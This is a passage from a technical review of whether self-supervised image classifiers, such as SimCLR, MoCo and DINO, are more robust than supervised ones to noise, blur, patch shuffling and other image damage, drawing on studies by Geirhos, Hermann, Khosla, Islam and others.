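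The researchers showed each picture for 200 milliseconds and followed it with a noise pattern, which limits feedback in the brain. This makes the comparison fairer, because most image classifiers process a picture in a single forward pass. The observers then chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. ImageNet's categories are much finer, with over a hundred breeds of dog, so the researchers summed a network's probabilities for all the ImageNet categories within each everyday one. Guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. People did about as well as three supervised networks when only the colours changed, and better on all the other distortions.

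The 2020 comparison tested eight self-supervised networks, all contrastive and based on ResNet-50. Five used InsDis, MoCo, MoCo v2, PIRL and InfoMin respectively, and the other three were SimCLR networks of normal, double and quadruple width. Each classified pictures with a linear probe. Most scored within the range of the supervised networks on every distortion. SimCLR did much better than the other self-supervised networks on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images, and came close to human accuracy on uniform noise. The researchers report no such lead on blurred images, which were the closest of the twelve distortions to low resolution.

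These three exceptions may have a common cause. The researchers turned the pictures grey and cut their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. High-pass filtering also tends to leave a low-contrast picture, because it removes the strong low-frequency waves. SimCLR's colour distortion randomly changes the contrast of its training views and turns some of them grey. Its lead may therefore come partly from training on grey, low-contrast pictures rather than from a special tolerance of noise, though the paper doesn't test this.

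Under heavy noise, the networks also made similar mistakes. People spread their wrong answers over many categories, but a supervised ResNet-50 answered "knife" for almost everything, while InsDis, MoCo v2 and the widest SimCLR network answered "clock". *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier version of the 2018 study, suggests that networks may process noise as part of an object's texture, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the picture. The 2020 paper infers that supervised training does not cause this behaviour. However, the self-supervised networks' final layers were trained on labels, so the inference applies only to the features.

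### Training on one noise and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues also trained networks on distorted pictures. They used a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs and the roughly one fifth of ImageNet that fits the everyday categories. For this experiment they added salt-and-pepper noise, at strengths from 10% to 95% of pixels. Even the weakest noise was ten times the rate Cole and colleagues used.

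A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin but rarely generalised to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. The researchers then trained two networks on a mixture of eight kinds of picture, leaving out one of the two noises each time. Accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. They have no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, but based on informal comparisons they expected people to find the two noises about equally hard.

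Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise both have equal power at all frequencies, but salt-and-pepper noise destroys some pixels and leaves the rest intact, while uniform noise shifts nearly every pixel. A network could therefore learn to handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring pure black and white and relying on the other pixels, but that strategy fails on uniform noise. This is only a possible explanation, because Geirhos and colleagues don't examine what their networks learned.

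SimCLR's success with uniform noise may not extend to salt-and-pepper noise, which the 2020 comparison didn't include. These results show that a network that copes with one type of noise can fail almost completely on the other.

### Errors on the same images

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. To measure whether they fail on the same ones, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency. It takes the share of pictures that two observers get both right or both wrong, and corrects it for the agreement expected by chance. If the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

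$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

With *c*_obs for the agreement actually observed, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A κ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same pictures. Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each 95% accurate agree on 90% of pictures even if they never fail on the same one. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, so κ in this case would be about −0.05.

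On silhouettes, people averaged 75% accuracy and supervised networks 54%. Two observers with these accuracies would agree on 52% of images by chance (0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46). If they agreed on 68%, κ would be 0.16/0.48, or about 0.33. Because their accuracies differ by 21 points, they could agree on at most 79%, which limits κ to about 0.56. Unequal accuracy could therefore account for some of the gap between people and networks. But Geirhos and colleagues found κ values close to zero on line drawings and on pictures with conflicting shape and texture, so it can't be the whole explanation.

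The 2020 comparison of self-supervised and supervised networks used these two sets and the silhouettes. People were fairly consistent with one another (average κ of 0.32), but neither kind of network was consistent with people. Self-supervised networks were as consistent with supervised ones as networks within either group were with each other. This is perhaps the most direct evidence for the view, because it shows that the two kinds of network tend to misclassify the same pictures, which similar overall accuracy would not show.

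However, contrastive and supervised networks both learned from ImageNet, so their consistent errors could come from the shared training data and don't prove that the networks work in the same way. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested the effect of training data with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which the style of a random painting replaces each photograph's texture. On line drawings, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, which is a different convolutional network, had a κ of 0.68 when both had learned from ordinary ImageNet. Two ResNet-50s had a κ of only 0.10 when one had learned from the stylised copy instead. On silhouettes, the difference almost disappeared (0.71 and 0.67). The training images can thus affect errors more than the architecture does, and they might also affect them more than the training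 objective does.

### Shape against texture

The pictures with conflicting shape and texture, like the cat with an elephant's skin, come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They started only from pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. The score, called shape bias, is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture.

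People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a supervised ResNet-50. The same architecture reached 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer helps to predict the category. It also became more robust to almost every distortion tested. Geirhos and colleagues had changed the training images but not the objective, so this result supports the view that the objective matters less than the data. However, the stylised network did worse than the ordinary one on blurred images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this is because the paintings used to stylise the training images contain too much fine detail. A preference for shape therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can do without fine detail.

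In the 2020 comparison, SimCLR relied less on texture than most of the other self-supervised networks. Its shape bias was around 40%, far below that of humans but nearly twice that of a supervised ResNet-50. SimCLR therefore stood out in this test as well as on noise, but the paper does not establish whether SimCLR's objective or its augmentations were responsible.

### SimCLR's objective or its augmentations

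In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith controlled for SimCLR's augmentations and long training schedule by training a supervised ResNet-50 with both. They compared it with an ordinary supervised network, with SimCLR and with networks trained on other self-supervised tasks, including rotation and exemplar. In the rotation task, the network predicts whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Exemplar is an older method that, like SimCLR, pulls together the features of altered copies of a picture.

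| ResNet-50 trained with | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Labels and SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |

SimCLR's recipe raised the supervised network's shape bias from 21.9% to 40.4%, slightly above SimCLR's own 37.0%. SimCLR's lower reliance on texture can therefore be explained without its objective. In separate runs, the researchers added augmentations to a supervised network one at a time. Colour distortion raised shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, and adding blur took it to 30.7%. SimCLR uses both of these but not noise, which had the largest effect of any single augmentation they tried. In another run, training three times as long raised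 shape bias from 55.2% to 62.2%, so some of the supervised network's gain from SimCLR's recipe may come from the longer schedule.

The columns of answers also show that shape bias can be misleading, because it rises when a network recognises fewer textures. The rotation network had a higher shape bias than the ordinary supervised network because it recognised far fewer textures. It gave the correct shape only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%) and was a much weaker classifier overall. SimCLR's higher shape bias also came mostly from recognising fewer textures. The supervised control, by contrast, gave clearly more shape answers than the ordinary network.

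The researchers found small but significant differences between training objectives, and the tasks ranked similarly on a second architecture, AlexNet. However, the tasks also used different augmentations, which may explain some of the difference between rotation and exemplar.

The same supervised controls later helped to explain SimCLR's lead on distorted pictures. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared two of them, one of normal width and one four times as wide, with SimCLR networks of the same widths. The supervised networks generalised to the distortions just as SimCLR did. The researchers concluded that the augmentations, rather than the contrastive objective, had made the crucial difference. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of published models, because the architecture and augmentations are matched. However, the test covers only one self-supervised method and uses only that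 method's augmentations. The two objectives might behave less similarly with others.

These SimCLR networks learned from clean photographs, and their training included blur, which Cole and colleagues left out. The results therefore don't show that SimCLR would also match its controls after pretraining on low-resolution images.

### Keeping the labels and changing the loss

A different way to isolate the loss is to keep the labels and make the training contrastive. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, changed SimCLR's loss so that a view's partners include every other view in the batch with the same label. If *P*(*i*) is the set of partners of view *i*, the loss for that view is

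$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Each term in the sum is SimCLR's loss for one partner, and the full loss is the average of these terms. With 6,144 images per batch and 1,000 equally common categories, a view has about 13 partners instead of one. The training therefore pulls together different photographs of spaniels, which SimCLR would push apart. The engineer then trains a linear probe, as with SimCLR.

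Khosla and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-C and reported mean corruption error (mCE), which averages a network's errors over many corruptions on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. They also reported relative mCE, which is based on how much a network's error rises from clean to corrupted images. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Network | Loss | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
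| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 68.6 | 96.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised contrastive | 67.2 | 94.6 |
| ResNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 52.4 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-200 | Supervised contrastive | 50.6 | 66.5 |

The contrastive loss lowered mCE slightly in both cases, by 1.4 and 1.8 points. Khosla and colleagues present this as a gain in robustness, and the better relative scores suggest that higher clean accuracy doesn't account for all of it. The gain is much smaller than the 16.2-point difference between the two cross-entropy networks, although these differed in augmentation as well as depth. The table gives one score per network without error bars, so it's hard to say how much retraining would change the result.

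This experiment separates the form of the loss from the use of labels. Networks trained with a contrastive loss and labels are slightly more robust than those trained with cross-entropy on the same labels. SimCLR, which uses a contrastive loss without labels, matched its supervised controls on the Tübingen distortions. Neither result suggests that contrastive training makes a network fragile when images are degraded only at test time.

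### What the larger comparison changed

For the 2021 study, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of images and used 85,120 answers, most of them new, from 90 people. They also published average accuracies, which let readers check the claim that self-supervised networks fall within the supervised range. The table compares the eight networks from 2020 with a supervised ResNet-50.

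| Network | Average accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| InsDis | 46.8% | 0.138 |
| PIRL | 48.9% | 0.141 |
| MoCo | 50.2% | 0.149 |
| InfoMin | 57.1% | 0.168 |
| MoCo v2 | 57.1% | 0.177 |
| SimCLR | 59.6% | 0.179 |
| SimCLR, double width | 64.4% | 0.180 |
| SimCLR, quadruple width | 67.7% | 0.179 |

The supervised range is a loose standard because it runs from 40.1% for SqueezeNet, a very small network, to 62.1% for DenseNet-201. Among the networks of normal width, self-supervised accuracy ranged from nine points below the supervised ResNet-50 to nearly four points above it, so the choice of method matters, though the objective may not be the reason. MoCo v2, which is MoCo with heavier augmentation and a projection head, both borrowed from SimCLR, scored seven points higher than MoCo. Only SimCLR had supervised controls with matching augmentations,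 so the low scores of InsDis and PIRL might come from either their objectives or their augmentations. They might also come from weaker features, since these are absolute accuracies and not relative drops.

All eight self-supervised networks were less consistent with people than the supervised ResNet-50. Their κ averages 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the 24 standard supervised networks. In a regression on all 52 models, the researchers found no significant overall effect of the objective on this measure (*p* = 0.10), but with so few self-supervised networks a modest effect would be easy to miss. They also found that the effect depended on the size of the training set. That result probably rests on very few networks, and perhaps only on CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million photographs to their captions.

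The amount of training data made the largest difference. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million images averaged 67.7%, almost 12 points more than the ordinary one. Noisy Student, a supervised network that also learned from 300 million images with machine-made labels, reached 82.9% and beat people by a wide margin. CLIP did well with a vision transformer (70.8%) but poorly with a ResNet-50, which again suggests that an objective alone doesn't make a network robust. Networks did worse than people in 2018, but by 2021 the best ones matched or beat people on most of the test sets, although they still made different errors from people.

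The self-supervised networks in these studies were all contrastive, convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so the results do not cover masked autoencoders or newer models such as DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Those two are vision transformers that learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so they differ from a supervised ResNet-50 in objective, architecture and data at once. If one of them scored well on distorted pictures, that would not by itself count against the view. Testing the view would require a supervised transformer trained on the same images with the same augmentations, which is hard to build because most of those images have no labels.

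## The view that self-supervised models cope better with damaged test images

A third view is that self-supervised networks cope better than supervised ones with damaged test images when both were trained on clean photographs. If so, an engineer with clean training images and a poor camera should prefer self-supervised features, even if they give slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* provides the main evidence for this view in its downstream test, meaning a test on the task that a network performs after pretraining. The paper's other experiment, which damaged the pretraining images, mostly favoured supervised learning.

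### The downstream test

The researchers downloaded eleven published ResNet-50 networks, two supervised and nine contrastive, all pretrained on clean ImageNet. They froze the networks and scored them with a nearest-neighbour classifier on five other datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (everyday objects at 96 pixels), a set of 196 car models, and a set of 70 aircraft types.

The damage was neither noise nor downsampling. It was gamma distortion and patch shuffling. Gamma distortion brightens or darkens an image by changing each pixel value *x*, on a scale from 0 to 255, to

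$$x' = 255\left(\frac{x}{255}\right)^{\gamma}$$

rounded to a whole number. A mid-grey of 128 becomes about 222 at γ = 0.2 and about 8 at γ = 5. Rounding also loses information. At γ = 5, if the program rounds down, the darkest 85 of the 256 levels all become black.

Patch shuffling cuts an image into square patches. Global shuffling rearranges the patches and leaves each one intact, while local shuffling keeps the patches in place and scrambles the pixels inside them. The order is random but the same for every image. The researchers tested each network on six kinds of damage per dataset: two strengths of gamma, and two patch sizes for each kind of shuffling.

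The two supervised networks had average relative drops of 39.8% and 40.7% across all five datasets. The nine contrastive networks all looked more robust, with average drops ranging from 32.8% for one version of MoCo v2 to 36.5% for SimCLR v2.

Part of this advantage comes from the self-supervised models' low accuracy on clean pictures. The MoCo v2 network with the smallest average drop was only 13.1% accurate on clean pictures of cars, compared with 26.8% for the first supervised network. On damaged pictures of cars, the MoCo v2 network averaged 8.3% and the supervised network 13.1%, which matches the MoCo v2 network's accuracy on clean ones. The researchers acknowledge that relative drops become unreliable when clean accuracies differ too much.

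DeepCluster-v2 allows a fairer comparison because its clean accuracy almost equals the first supervised network's on two of the datasets. It learns by grouping similar images into clusters, and the paper counts it as contrastive. On CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 65.0% for DeepCluster-v2 and 65.1% for the supervised network, the relative drops were 41.1% and 45.3%. On aircraft, where both had a clean accuracy of 40.3%, the drops were 38.9% and 39.9%. DeepCluster-v2 therefore lost less accuracy on both datasets, but the contrastive advantage is smaller here than in the overall averages.

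### Scrambled fine detail

One of the six kinds of damage is close to a loss of resolution. On the car and aircraft pictures, the finer local shuffling scrambled the pixels within blocks of 4 by 4. This leaves each block's average unchanged, so shrinking the picture by a factor of four in each direction by averaging the blocks would give the same result before and after the damage. The scrambling replaces the true detail below that scale with false detail. The paper's appendix lists the accuracies.

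| Network | Cars, clean | Cars, scrambled | Aircraft, clean | Aircraft, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, first | 26.8% | 16.0% | 40.3% | 25.5% |
| Supervised, second | 28.8% | 15.8% | 46.9% | 29.8% |
| BYOL | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 31.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 23.4% | 18.7% | 39.2% | 31.4% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 22.7% | 16.7% | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| SimCLR v2 | 17.7% | 14.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% |

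BYOL and Barlow Twins (which makes the features of two views agree without letting individual features duplicate one another) started below both supervised networks and finished above them, which a low starting point can't explain. On the question of fine detail, this result supports the view better than the overall averages do, though the researchers do not single it out.

However, differences in augmentation may explain this result. Contrastive recipes usually include random blur, which ordinary supervised recipes leave out. The researchers matched augmentations only for networks they trained themselves, and this test used downloaded ones. Gamma distortion has the same problem. They chose it because it isn't a standard augmentation, but contrastive training already includes similar random changes in brightness and contrast.

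The labelled images used as neighbours probably had the same damage as the test images, because the paper describes applying each transformation to the entire dataset. The results after full fine-tuning also suggest this, since a supervised network still scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10 when the images had been cut into 64 patches and rearranged, which would be hard without training on rearranged images. If the neighbours were damaged too, the test measures how well features separate categories when every image has the same damage, not how well a classifier that learned from clean images handles damaged ones.

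Fine-tuning brings the clean accuracies much closer together, so it also helps to check whether the low starting points affected the comparison. After fine-tuning, the supervised network's relative drop averaged 26.1% over the five datasets, compared with 21.5% for MoCo v2. MoCo v2 was also more accurate on clean images of cars (85.7% against 75.1%). Barlow Twins did worse than the supervised network, with a drop of 28.7%, although its drop with nearest neighbours was one of the smaller ones. The researchers fine-tuned it with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), which may have contributed to its larger drop.

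### Transformers and masked image modelling

The researchers repeated the test with vision transformers on three of the datasets. The transformers included DeiT, a supervised model trained with heavy augmentation, and the masked autoencoder MAE.

| Network | Training | Relative drop, STL-10 | Relative drop, CIFAR-10 | Relative drop, CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
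| ViT | Labels | 27.1% | 32.3% | 49.0% | 79.9% |
| DeiT | Labels | 23.3% | 25.0% | 37.7% | 78.2% |
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive | 22.3% | 22.9% | 36.2% | 82.3% |
| DINO | Contrastive | 20.1% | 20.9% | 33.7% | 83.9% |
| MAE | Masked | 27.2% | 20.0% | 29.0% | 53.7% |

The two contrastive transformers had smaller drops than both supervised ones. But the two supervised networks differ by 11.3 points on CIFAR-100, while DeiT and DINO differ by 4.0. The choice of supervised training recipe therefore matters more here than the choice between supervised and contrastive training.

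MAE is an exception to this pattern, with the largest drop of the five models on STL-10 and the smallest on both CIFAR datasets. Its small drops are misleading because its features give poor nearest-neighbour accuracy even on undamaged images. On damaged CIFAR-100 images it averaged 38.1% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for DINO and 40.8% for the supervised ViT.

MAE was also vulnerable to changes in brightness. Brightening the STL-10 images with γ = 0.2 reduced its accuracy by 7.9%, compared with 0.6% for DINO, 1.1% for DeiT and 7.2% for ViT. MAE trains with far less augmentation than DINO, so these results again fit an explanation based on augmentation better than one based on the absence of labels.

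### Features that stay spread out

The researchers propose a different mechanism, in which contrastive training keeps features spread out within a category, while supervised training compresses them. A contrastive network has to distinguish photographs of the same category, so it may keep a richer set of features. If damage destroys some of them, the network may still be able to identify the category from the others.

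They measure the spread with a quantity called uniformity. For a network *f* whose feature vectors have length 1, and for pairs of images *x*₀ and *x*₁ drawn at random from a dataset,

$$U = -\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\lVert f(x_0)-f(x_1)\rVert^2}\right]$$

*U* would be 0 if all images had the same features, and 4 if every pair of feature vectors were at right angles, because every squared distance would then be 2. Close pairs contribute most to the average, so a few tight clusters can lower *U* considerably. Drawing both images from one category gives the uniformity within that category.

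The researchers tracked *U* while training ResNet-18 networks (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) on CIFAR-10. MoCo v2 ended with an overall *U* between 2.5 and 3. Networks trained with cross-entropy or with the supervised contrastive loss ended between 1.25 and 2.2. Within categories, *U* rose during training for MoCo v2 and fell for the other two. The supervised contrastive loss has almost the same form as MoCo's, so the labels seem to cause the compression.

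To test whether spread affects robustness, they added a small term to the cross-entropy loss, with a weight of 0.01, to reward a larger *U*. They trained another network with the term's sign reversed to penalise spread.

| Training | *U* on clean images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, γ = 5 | Accuracy, local shuffling | Accuracy, global shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.98 | 94.18% | 72.85% | 37.85% | 39.70% |
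| Spread rewarded | 2.69 | 94.21% | 74.47% | 42.22% | 44.34% |
| Spread penalised | 1.12 | 94.56% | 71.50% | 36.15% | 37.88% |

Rewarding spread raised accuracy under every kind of damage and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, while penalising it lowered accuracy on damaged images. Only one term of the loss changes, so this is better evidence than a correlation between different methods. It shows that more spread can make a supervised network more robust, at least on CIFAR-10, but not that spread is why the published contrastive networks did well. The researchers call it only part of the explanation.

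### ImageNet-C and self-supervision as an added task

Results on ImageNet-C support this view less. In *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning*, Islam, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained five ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 400 epochs each. One used cross-entropy, one used MoCo v2, and one used the supervised contrastive loss. The fourth combined MoCo v2's loss with cross-entropy, and the fifth combined it with the supervised contrastive loss. They trained all the final classifiers on clean images.

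The table gives the average error over ImageNet-C's four groups of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital), without the usual scaling by AlexNet's errors. The relative drops are calculated from that error and the clean accuracy. Spread is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between images of the same category.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C | Relative drop | Spread within categories |
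|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.6% | 60.8% | 49% | 0.32 |
| MoCo v2 | 66.1% | 68.9% | 53% | 0.54 |
| Supervised contrastive | 77.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 0.45 |
| Cross-entropy + MoCo v2 | 77.5% | 54.3% | 41% | 0.28 |
| Supervised contrastive + MoCo v2 | 77.1% | 54.4% | 41% | 0.48 |

The purely self-supervised network, MoCo v2, had the highest error and the largest relative drop. It lost slightly fewer points than the cross-entropy network (34.9 against 37.4), but neither measure gives it a clear advantage. Islam and colleagues conclude that contrastive losses generally improve robustness, with MoCo v2 as the exception, but that exception is the most important result for comparing learning with and without labels. They report only the average over the four groups, so MoCo v2 might still have done relatively well on blur or on noise.

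These figures also count against spread as a general explanation. MoCo v2 had the most spread within categories and the highest error, while the combination of cross-entropy and MoCo v2 had the least spread and one of the lowest errors. Islam and colleagues were surprised by the combination's low spread and suspect that their measure doesn't describe the features properly. Their measure also differs from *U*.

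The two combined networks belong to a different line of work, in which self-supervision supplements labels instead of replacing them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) argued for this approach in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. A network trained this way has two final parts, one for each task, on top of shared features. Islam and colleagues simply add the two losses,

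$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{self}}$$

where α sets the weight of the self-supervised task. They got the best accuracy on clean ImageNet with α = 1. Adding MoCo v2's loss to cross-entropy reduced the error on ImageNet-C by 6.5 points.

However, the combined network also trained with MoCo v2's colour changes and blur, while the plain cross-entropy network had only crops and flips. Islam and colleagues therefore trained another cross-entropy network with the stronger augmentations. This raised accuracy from 35.8% to 41.2% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories, where the combined network scored 41.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, accuracy rose from 3.4% to 8.0%, compared with 7.7% for the combined network. The augmentations thus account for the whole gain on both sets.

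The corresponding figure for ImageNet-C is hard to interpret. The paper gives an error of 68.9 for the strongly augmented network, which would make it much worse than the plain one at 60.8. It also gives 78.5 for a standard published ResNet-50 whose scores on the other two sets are close to the plain network's. The 68.9 and 78.5 may be on the usual AlexNet scale, and the 60.8 may be unscaled. In that case augmentation improved robustness here too, but the paper doesn't say so.

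Islam and colleagues also attacked the networks with tiny pixel changes calculated to cause errors. The plain cross-entropy network lost the least accuracy. They suggest that contrastive networks learn more local features and are therefore more sensitive to local changes. These attacks differ greatly from random noise, but the result is another reason not to assume that contrastive features are generally more stable.

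### Blur, resolution and noise in medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Navarro, Watanabe and colleagues (2021) tested networks on medical images with damage closer to noise and downsampling. They pretrained the networks on jigsaw puzzles, in which a program cuts an image into pieces and shuffles them, and the network learns to work out the original arrangement. This method is self-supervised but not contrastive.

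They then fine-tuned one network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and another to outline organs in CT scans, and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the same labelled images. On clean X-rays, the self-supervised network was 76.1% accurate and the supervised one 73.9%. On clean CT scans, the self-supervised network had a Dice score of 0.910 and the supervised one 0.900. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline and equals 1 for a perfect match.

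The researchers damaged the test images in seven ways, each at five strengths. Three were kinds of noise, and the others changed brightness, contrast, sharpness (by Gaussian blur) and resolution. On X-rays, the self-supervised network was more accurate under all seven. The difference was highly significant (*p* < 0.001) for brightness, blur and resolution, but not for any of the three kinds of noise. On CT scans, it did better under six, and the difference was highly significant for brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise and resolution. Under impulse noise (similar to salt-and-pepper noise), both networks' Dice scores fell to about 0.1, and the self-supervised network did slightly worse.

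These results suggest that self-supervised pretraining helps with low resolution at test time, but they provide no evidence that it helps with salt-and-pepper noise. Navarro and colleagues compare the models' scores on damaged images, not how far each score drops from its clean-image level, so part of each difference may reflect one model's better score on clean images.

The larger problem is that the self-supervised networks were trained on many more images. For the X-ray task, the researchers used 1% of the training set as labelled data and gave the other 99% only to the jigsaw network. For the CT task, both networks had eight labelled scans, and the jigsaw network had another 913 unlabelled ones. The researchers attribute the robustness partly to these extra images and partly to learning about spatial arrangement from the puzzles, but their experiment can't separate the two. It does show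 a practical benefit, since hospitals often have many scans but few labels, and a supervised network can't use the unlabelled scans.

### Heavy salt-and-pepper noise on road surfaces

*Robustness Evaluation of a JEPA-Based Model and YOLO for Pavement Distress Classification*, a preprint on road inspection by Amiri, Golroo and colleagues, compares two image classifiers under salt-and-pepper noise. One is YOLOv11m-cls, a supervised convolutional network. The other is StoP-JEPA, a self-supervised vision transformer that learns to predict the features of hidden patches from those of visible ones. The networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the comparison can't show whether self-supervision causes any difference in robustness.

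The task is to distinguish straight cracks from "alligator" cracks, which form a network like reptile skin. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on clean photographs and tested them on 200 others with nominal noise levels of 30%, 60% and 90%. The program that adds the noise picks pixels at random and can pick the same one more than once, so the 90% setting leaves about 41% of the pixels unchanged (e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.41).

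The most informative comparison is between two versions of the self-supervised network. One averages the features of all the patches before classifying, and the other uses the features of a single patch, which can draw on the rest of the image through the transformer's attention layers. Under extreme noise, the averaging version scored 7.06% and the single-patch version 61.71%. The score is the harmonic mean of the two categories' F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cracks found. Random guessing would score about 50%, but a network that put every photograph in one category would score zero, even though half its answers would be right. The averaging version's 7% therefore means that it had almost stopped using one category.

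Both versions of StoP-JEPA had the same self-supervised pretraining, so the way a network combines its patch features can determine whether it stays accurate under heavy noise. Amiri and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the type of damage, with YOLO more robust to blur and the averaging version of StoP-JEPA more robust to Gaussian noise. They suggest that averaging smooths out the many small errors of Gaussian noise but not the extreme values of salt-and-pepper noise.

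### Data, model size and the fairest comparison

Extra data could explain much of the advantage in the medical study, but it can't explain the advantage in the downstream test on ResNet-50s, where all the networks had the same architecture and were trained on ImageNet. Augmentation is the more likely cause there. In the fairest supervised comparison, by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues in 2021, SimCLR had no advantage over its matched supervised controls.

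Among the transformers, DeiT and MoCo v3 are the closest match. Their relative drops differ by only 1.0 to 2.1 points, and their augmentations are not identical.

The papers on DINOv2 and DINOv3 also report ImageNet-C scores, but these models were trained on much larger datasets, so the scores can't isolate the effect of self-supervision. Choosing a small model from either family doesn't solve the problem, because the small models are trained to imitate a much larger network and so benefit in part from its size and data.

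The best remaining evidence for the view is that BYOL and Barlow Twins overtook the supervised networks on scrambled pictures, and that MoCo v2 kept its advantage after fine-tuning. Neither result has a supervised control trained with the same augmentations. Running the downstream test on the supervised networks that Geirhos and colleagues used as controls for SimCLR would provide one. Adding noise and downsampling to the six kinds of damage would bring the test closer to the original puzzle.

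## Whether the damage comes during training or only at test

Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because some researchers damaged the pretraining images and others damaged only the images used afterwards.

Supervised learning did better in all three comparisons that damaged the pretraining images: the ImageNet experiment by Cole and colleagues, the pretraining test in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, and the CIFAR-10 comparison by Van Assel and colleagues. With clean pretraining images, the results are mixed. Contrastive networks had smaller relative drops in the downstream test, but SimCLR performed only as well as its matched controls in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, and MoCo v2 had no clear advantage in the tests by Islam and colleagues. Contrastive learning therefore seems to have particular difficulty learning from damaged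 images. Several papers offer explanations and remedies.

### Learning from damaged images

The pretraining test in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* used gamma distortion and patch shuffling, like the downstream test. The researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on damaged copies of CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with the same damage. To bring the clean accuracies close together, they trained the supervised network for 30 passes through the data, most of the contrastive ones for 200 and DINO for 600.

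In the table, "4×4" means a grid of 4 by 4 patches on each image. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so each patch is 8 pixels wide in a 4×4 grid and 4 pixels wide in an 8×8 grid. A finer grid makes global shuffling more harmful, but it makes local shuffling less harmful because the pixels move a shorter distance. All figures except clean accuracy are relative drops.

| Network | Clean accuracy | γ = 0.2 | Global 4×4 | Global 8×8 | Local 4×4 | Local 8×8 | Average drop |
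|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 89.5% | 2.4% | 15.0% | 26.4% | 26.3% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| MoCo v2 | 88.7% | 3.3% | 24.3% | 31.8% | 28.6% | 13.3% | 20.3% |
| BYOL | 88.4% | 6.4% | 23.7% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 15.0% | 21.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 88.9% | 9.4% | 23.1% | 31.2% | 29.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| DINO | 84.8% | 18.3% | 24.2% | 34.1% | 30.9% | 18.6% | 25.2% |

The supervised network had the smallest average drop. Except for DINO, the networks' clean accuracies are within about a point of each other, so relative drops are a fair measure. The result is also unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers trained MoCo v2 three times on clean images and three times on shuffled ones, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

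The 8×8 local shuffle, which scrambles the pixels within 4-by-4 blocks, most resembles a loss of resolution. MoCo v2 did as well as the supervised network on it, including in longer training runs (10.9% against 11.2%). Its disadvantage on CIFAR-10 therefore came mostly from the global shuffles.

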